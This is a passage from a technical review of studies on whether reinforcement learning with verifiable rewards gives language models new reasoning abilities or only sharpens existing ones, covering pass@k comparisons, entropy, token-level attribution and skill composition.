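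They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. The table tracks pass@1 and pass@256 (in per cent) on those training problems, 821 other Omni-MATH problems and MATH500.

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
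| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came before most of the loss in pass@256. By step 150, pass@1 on the new problems had risen by 14.9 of its eventual 18.1 points, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 of its eventual 5.2 points. Later training mainly improved pass@1 on the training problems.

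Even in this study, the base model doesn't always score higher at large k. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models had a higher pass@256 than the base model, by one to six problems out of 500.

Formatting also affects the comparison. The starting score of 34.5 on MATH500 is far below the 59.8 that Gao and colleagues measured for the same model. Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of the prompt, and note that base models then often write badly formatted or nonsensical responses. These faults greatly lower pass@1 but hardly affect pass@256, because one readable, correct answer in 256 attempts is enough. Part of the gain in pass@1 therefore probably comes from presenting answers properly.

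By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k at every k tested. This suggests that pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether lower entropy explains the narrower coverage. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. If RLVR had only lowered the temperature, raising it again should have restored the base model's pass@k, so the training must also have changed which responses are likely.

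Another argument for reweighting is based on perplexity. The base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability per token as its own more predictable responses. This evidence comes from only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely choices. For example, if 96 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and four have a probability of 0.05, the geometric mean is still 0.80, but the base model would make all four unlikely choices only about six times in a million.

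### Lucky guesses and other objections

A large k gives a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model did so for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

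This check may have been lenient. The paper prints two base-model responses as examples of correct reasoning on AIME. One sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. The response is better than a guess, but its reasoning isn't fully correct.

Other studies disagree about whether the pass@k curves cross. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that they crossed on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. On Zebra Puzzle, a synthetic logic task that pretraining data is less likely to cover, RLVR expanded the range of problems both models could solve. One caveat in the paper is that pass@k is sensitive to decoding settings.

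*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes its test of Qwen3-14B on 30 problems as decisive evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, a difference of only one problem.

Zhang and colleagues made a better-measured comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drawing 512 responses to each of 120 AIME problems. RLVR raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent, and the trained model was still 8.6 points ahead at pass@64. At pass@256 the two were nearly level, with 61.6 per cent for the base model and 61.4 for the trained one. In the same comparison for Qwen3-8B-Base, the base model was 1.5 points ahead at pass@256.

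### Can a base model fail at every k?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited sampling. Training expands this boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that was outside it before training.

Almost nothing qualifies as expansion if the definition is taken literally. The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unrestricted sampling, a model would eventually write any response that fits its length limit. In practice, a "new" response has to mean one too rare to appear in k samples.

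The sampling rule can change the answer too. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a top-p of 0.95, so at each position they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together have 95 per cent of the probability. If every right solution needs a token just outside this group, the base model fails however many samples are drawn. Training can then make the problem solvable by slightly raising that token's probability. Going from no successes to some therefore does not prove that the model gained new knowledge, unless the base model also fails with unrestricted sampling.

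### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues proposed a formula that relates a model's accuracy R to its entropy H during RLVR:

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the training results. According to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a summary of their paper under the same title, they trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and accuracy had made 76 per cent of its eventual gain.

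The formula has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. On this view, the model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left, which sounds very much like sharpening.

The exponential is close to linear at these levels of entropy. If entropy starts at 0.4 nats, for example, a 73 per cent fall gives 77 per cent of the total gain in accuracy. The fit therefore shows little more than that entropy falls at about the same pace as accuracy rises.

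The model that Jin and colleagues kept near its starting entropy gained as much accuracy as the others, so a fall in entropy that accompanies a gain in accuracy need not be its cause. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a library used in this kind of training, reports that Cui and colleagues' methods for controlling entropy beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent on a 32-billion-parameter one. However, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that accuracy suffered when entropy grew too large as well as when it collapsed.

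Low entropy can still stop progress. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that entropy limits the size of the training gradient. In GRPO, for example, a group of identical responses provides no training signal. This limit can explain why gains stop when entropy runs out, but it doesn't show that the earlier gains came from losing entropy.

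The covariance between log-probability and advantage is closer to a measure of strict sharpening. It is positive when training rewards responses that are already likely. Yu and colleagues compared the change in entropy that this covariance predicts with the actual change over 44 intervals between saved checkpoints. The prediction had the right sign in 42 of them, with a median error of about 13 per cent. In ordinary training, a fall in entropy is therefore a fairly good sign that training mostly rewarded responses that were already likely.

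### Estimates of the share

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of RLVR's gain they could recover by replacing some of the base model's tokens. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on the 120 AIME problems. Where the two models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1.

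All of the combined responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Simply making the base model start with this word raised its score from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that used the base model's own most probable token at the positions where the two models disagreed. Their scores allow a rough division of the gain:

| Change to the base model | pass@1 (%) | Share of the gain added (%) |
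|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| Also use the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 16 |
| Use the trained model's top token there instead | 18.4 | 40 |
| Use the trained model throughout | 19.3 | 9 |

Only the 16 per cent is sharpening in the strict sense, because it comes from committing to tokens the base model already favours. The opening word brings out an approach the base model can already follow but rarely starts. The 40 per cent comes from choices the base model disfavours, and an entropy loss would tend to suppress them.

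This division is approximate. The effects may overlap, so making the changes in a different order could give different shares. The base model's score also varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent across repeated runs, so the 1.5-point step from committing to its own tokens could be noise.

Based on power sampling on MATH500, estimates of the share of the training gain that comes from strict sharpening range from 18 per cent in this study to 87 per cent in Karan and Du's. Sharpening accounts for a larger share when the model starts with a low score and the training run is short.

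In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2 per cent were words such as "Alright" and "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut its score to 4.5 per cent. The benefit seems to depend on choosing the right token at a particular point rather than on a general habit of expressing doubt.

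The combination also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, 6.1 points more than the trained model. Its advantage over the base model was similar in size but less certain statistically. Most of RLVR's gain in accuracy therefore does not require the narrower coverage that RLVR produces. But the combination runs both models at every token, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for generating answers.

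Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divides the gain differently. The study compares 20 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All the starting models had already learned to write long solutions. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the effect of giving an answer within the token limit more or less often.
- Reliability is the effect of being right more or less often among finished responses.
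- Reach counts the trained model's success on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's success in the reverse case.

On physics problems, when each model had the same token limit as in training, finishing added an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. With tighter limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change on physics and MATH500 combined. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

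Even this small amount may be mostly chance. For 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, Yang drew more samples or read the responses, and found real differences in physics on only five. The main physics set contains only problems that another base model could sometimes solve, which limits the reach it can show, but reach was also small on an unfiltered set of 671 problems.

The gain in reliability could come from strict sharpening or from reweighting, and Yang's split doesn't distinguish between them. Evidence from some of the problems favours reweighting. In 28 cases where the starting model was right in only one to four of eight attempts, language-model readers identified 26 decisive steps. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's samples, and in 17 cases it had written the step in a wrong response without carrying it through. Counting how often the starting model's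 most common answer was right would show how much of the reliability gain sharpening alone could provide.

### Does longer training add more?

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and got right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5 per cent. But when the researchers continued a run for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, counting correct answers in any format. Better formatting can't explain that rise, though reweighting answers the model could already produce still could.

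The main claim that long training does more than sharpening comes from ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Yang, ProRL reported that such training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps.

On physics, ProRL v2's gain came from finishing more often within the 8,000-token limit used in its training. But it reliably solved three problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, and the reverse never happened. Two of the five cases that held up were also from ProRL v2. Yang's definition excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it left some attempts unfinished. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, and no other model checked would pass 2 points.

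These results suggest that long training can add some reach, but most of the gain is still finishing. They don't rule out larger effects on other kinds of tasks. Across the 16 models with a known number of training steps, longer training was only weakly associated with more reach (rank correlation 0.13). The models also differed in their data and algorithms, so the correlation is weak evidence of how extra steps would affect any one of them.

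### Combining old skills into new ones

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two camps, one that thinks RLVR brings out existing abilities and one that thinks it can create new ones, especially by combining skills. Their disagreement is partly about definitions.

Suppose a problem needs three independent steps, and a model gets each one right 5 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 8,000 attempts, so it has only about a 3 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 73 per cent of the time. Training has only made each step more likely, but the full solution is effectively new because the original model was unlikely to find it in any practical number of attempts.

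Whether models can combine skills they learned separately seems to depend on what they train on. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that combined those skills. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69 per cent, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to the combined problems. Accuracy didn't improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. On problems that needed a different strategy from the one in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

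Training on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving one required the answer to the other, then tested models on chains of three. The table compares two versions of each model, both trained with reinforcement learning but only one on the pairs. Scores are avg@8, in per cent.

| Parameters | Separate problems only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
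| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The models learned something about chaining that applies to chains longer than those they practised. But avg@8 measures average accuracy, so these scores don't show whether the models could already sometimes solve chains of three. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

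In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each solution to the number puzzle Countdown as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and produce tree shapes absent from the training problems. The models learned balanced shapes such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones, and still struggled with shapes such as a − (b × (c + d)), where the calculation nests to the right.

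Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can if the model already has the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found otherwise for chains of calculations in finite fields. The model had the separate skills, but reinforcement learning improved its performance on chains of three to five parts only when earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.

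The two experiments may conflict because their models succeeded at different rates before training. A model that gets each part right 30 per cent of the time completes a five-part chain about once in 400 attempts, so small groups of responses would almost never contain a success to reward. A few worked examples, or an easier first stage, could raise that rate enough for learning to start. Repeating both experiments with the same initial success rate would test this.

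### Do the findings apply to the largest models?

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The companies behind the most capable systems don't publish their full training methods. Outside researchers would need to sample a system before and after reinforcement learning to compare its pass@k.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the cross-domain study, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME. Yue and colleagues tested a different trained model of that size on the same exam and found that the base model overtook it. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with 7 billion or more parameters had more reach than any smaller model. Part of their reach came from how they wrote their answers, since the 32-billion-parameter model's reach fell from 1.3 to 0.4 points when Yang used a more lenient judge.

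The type of task may matter more than size. In most of these studies, the model gives one response to a self-contained problem, and Yue and colleagues suggest that a model might learn more by interacting with an environment over several turns. *KARL* reports this kind of result for models trained to search for information, which solved prompts on which they had previously failed every attempt. But a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails 16 in a row about 85 per cent of the time, so the original model might also solve some of those prompts if given more attempts.

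A model of any size can learn from a reward for correct answers only once it produces a correct answer, whether by luck, with a hint or after practice on easier problems. How much it then gains depends on its pretraining, its tasks and the length of its training, so the share of the gain that comes from sharpening in small models can't be assumed to hold for a system that trained differently.
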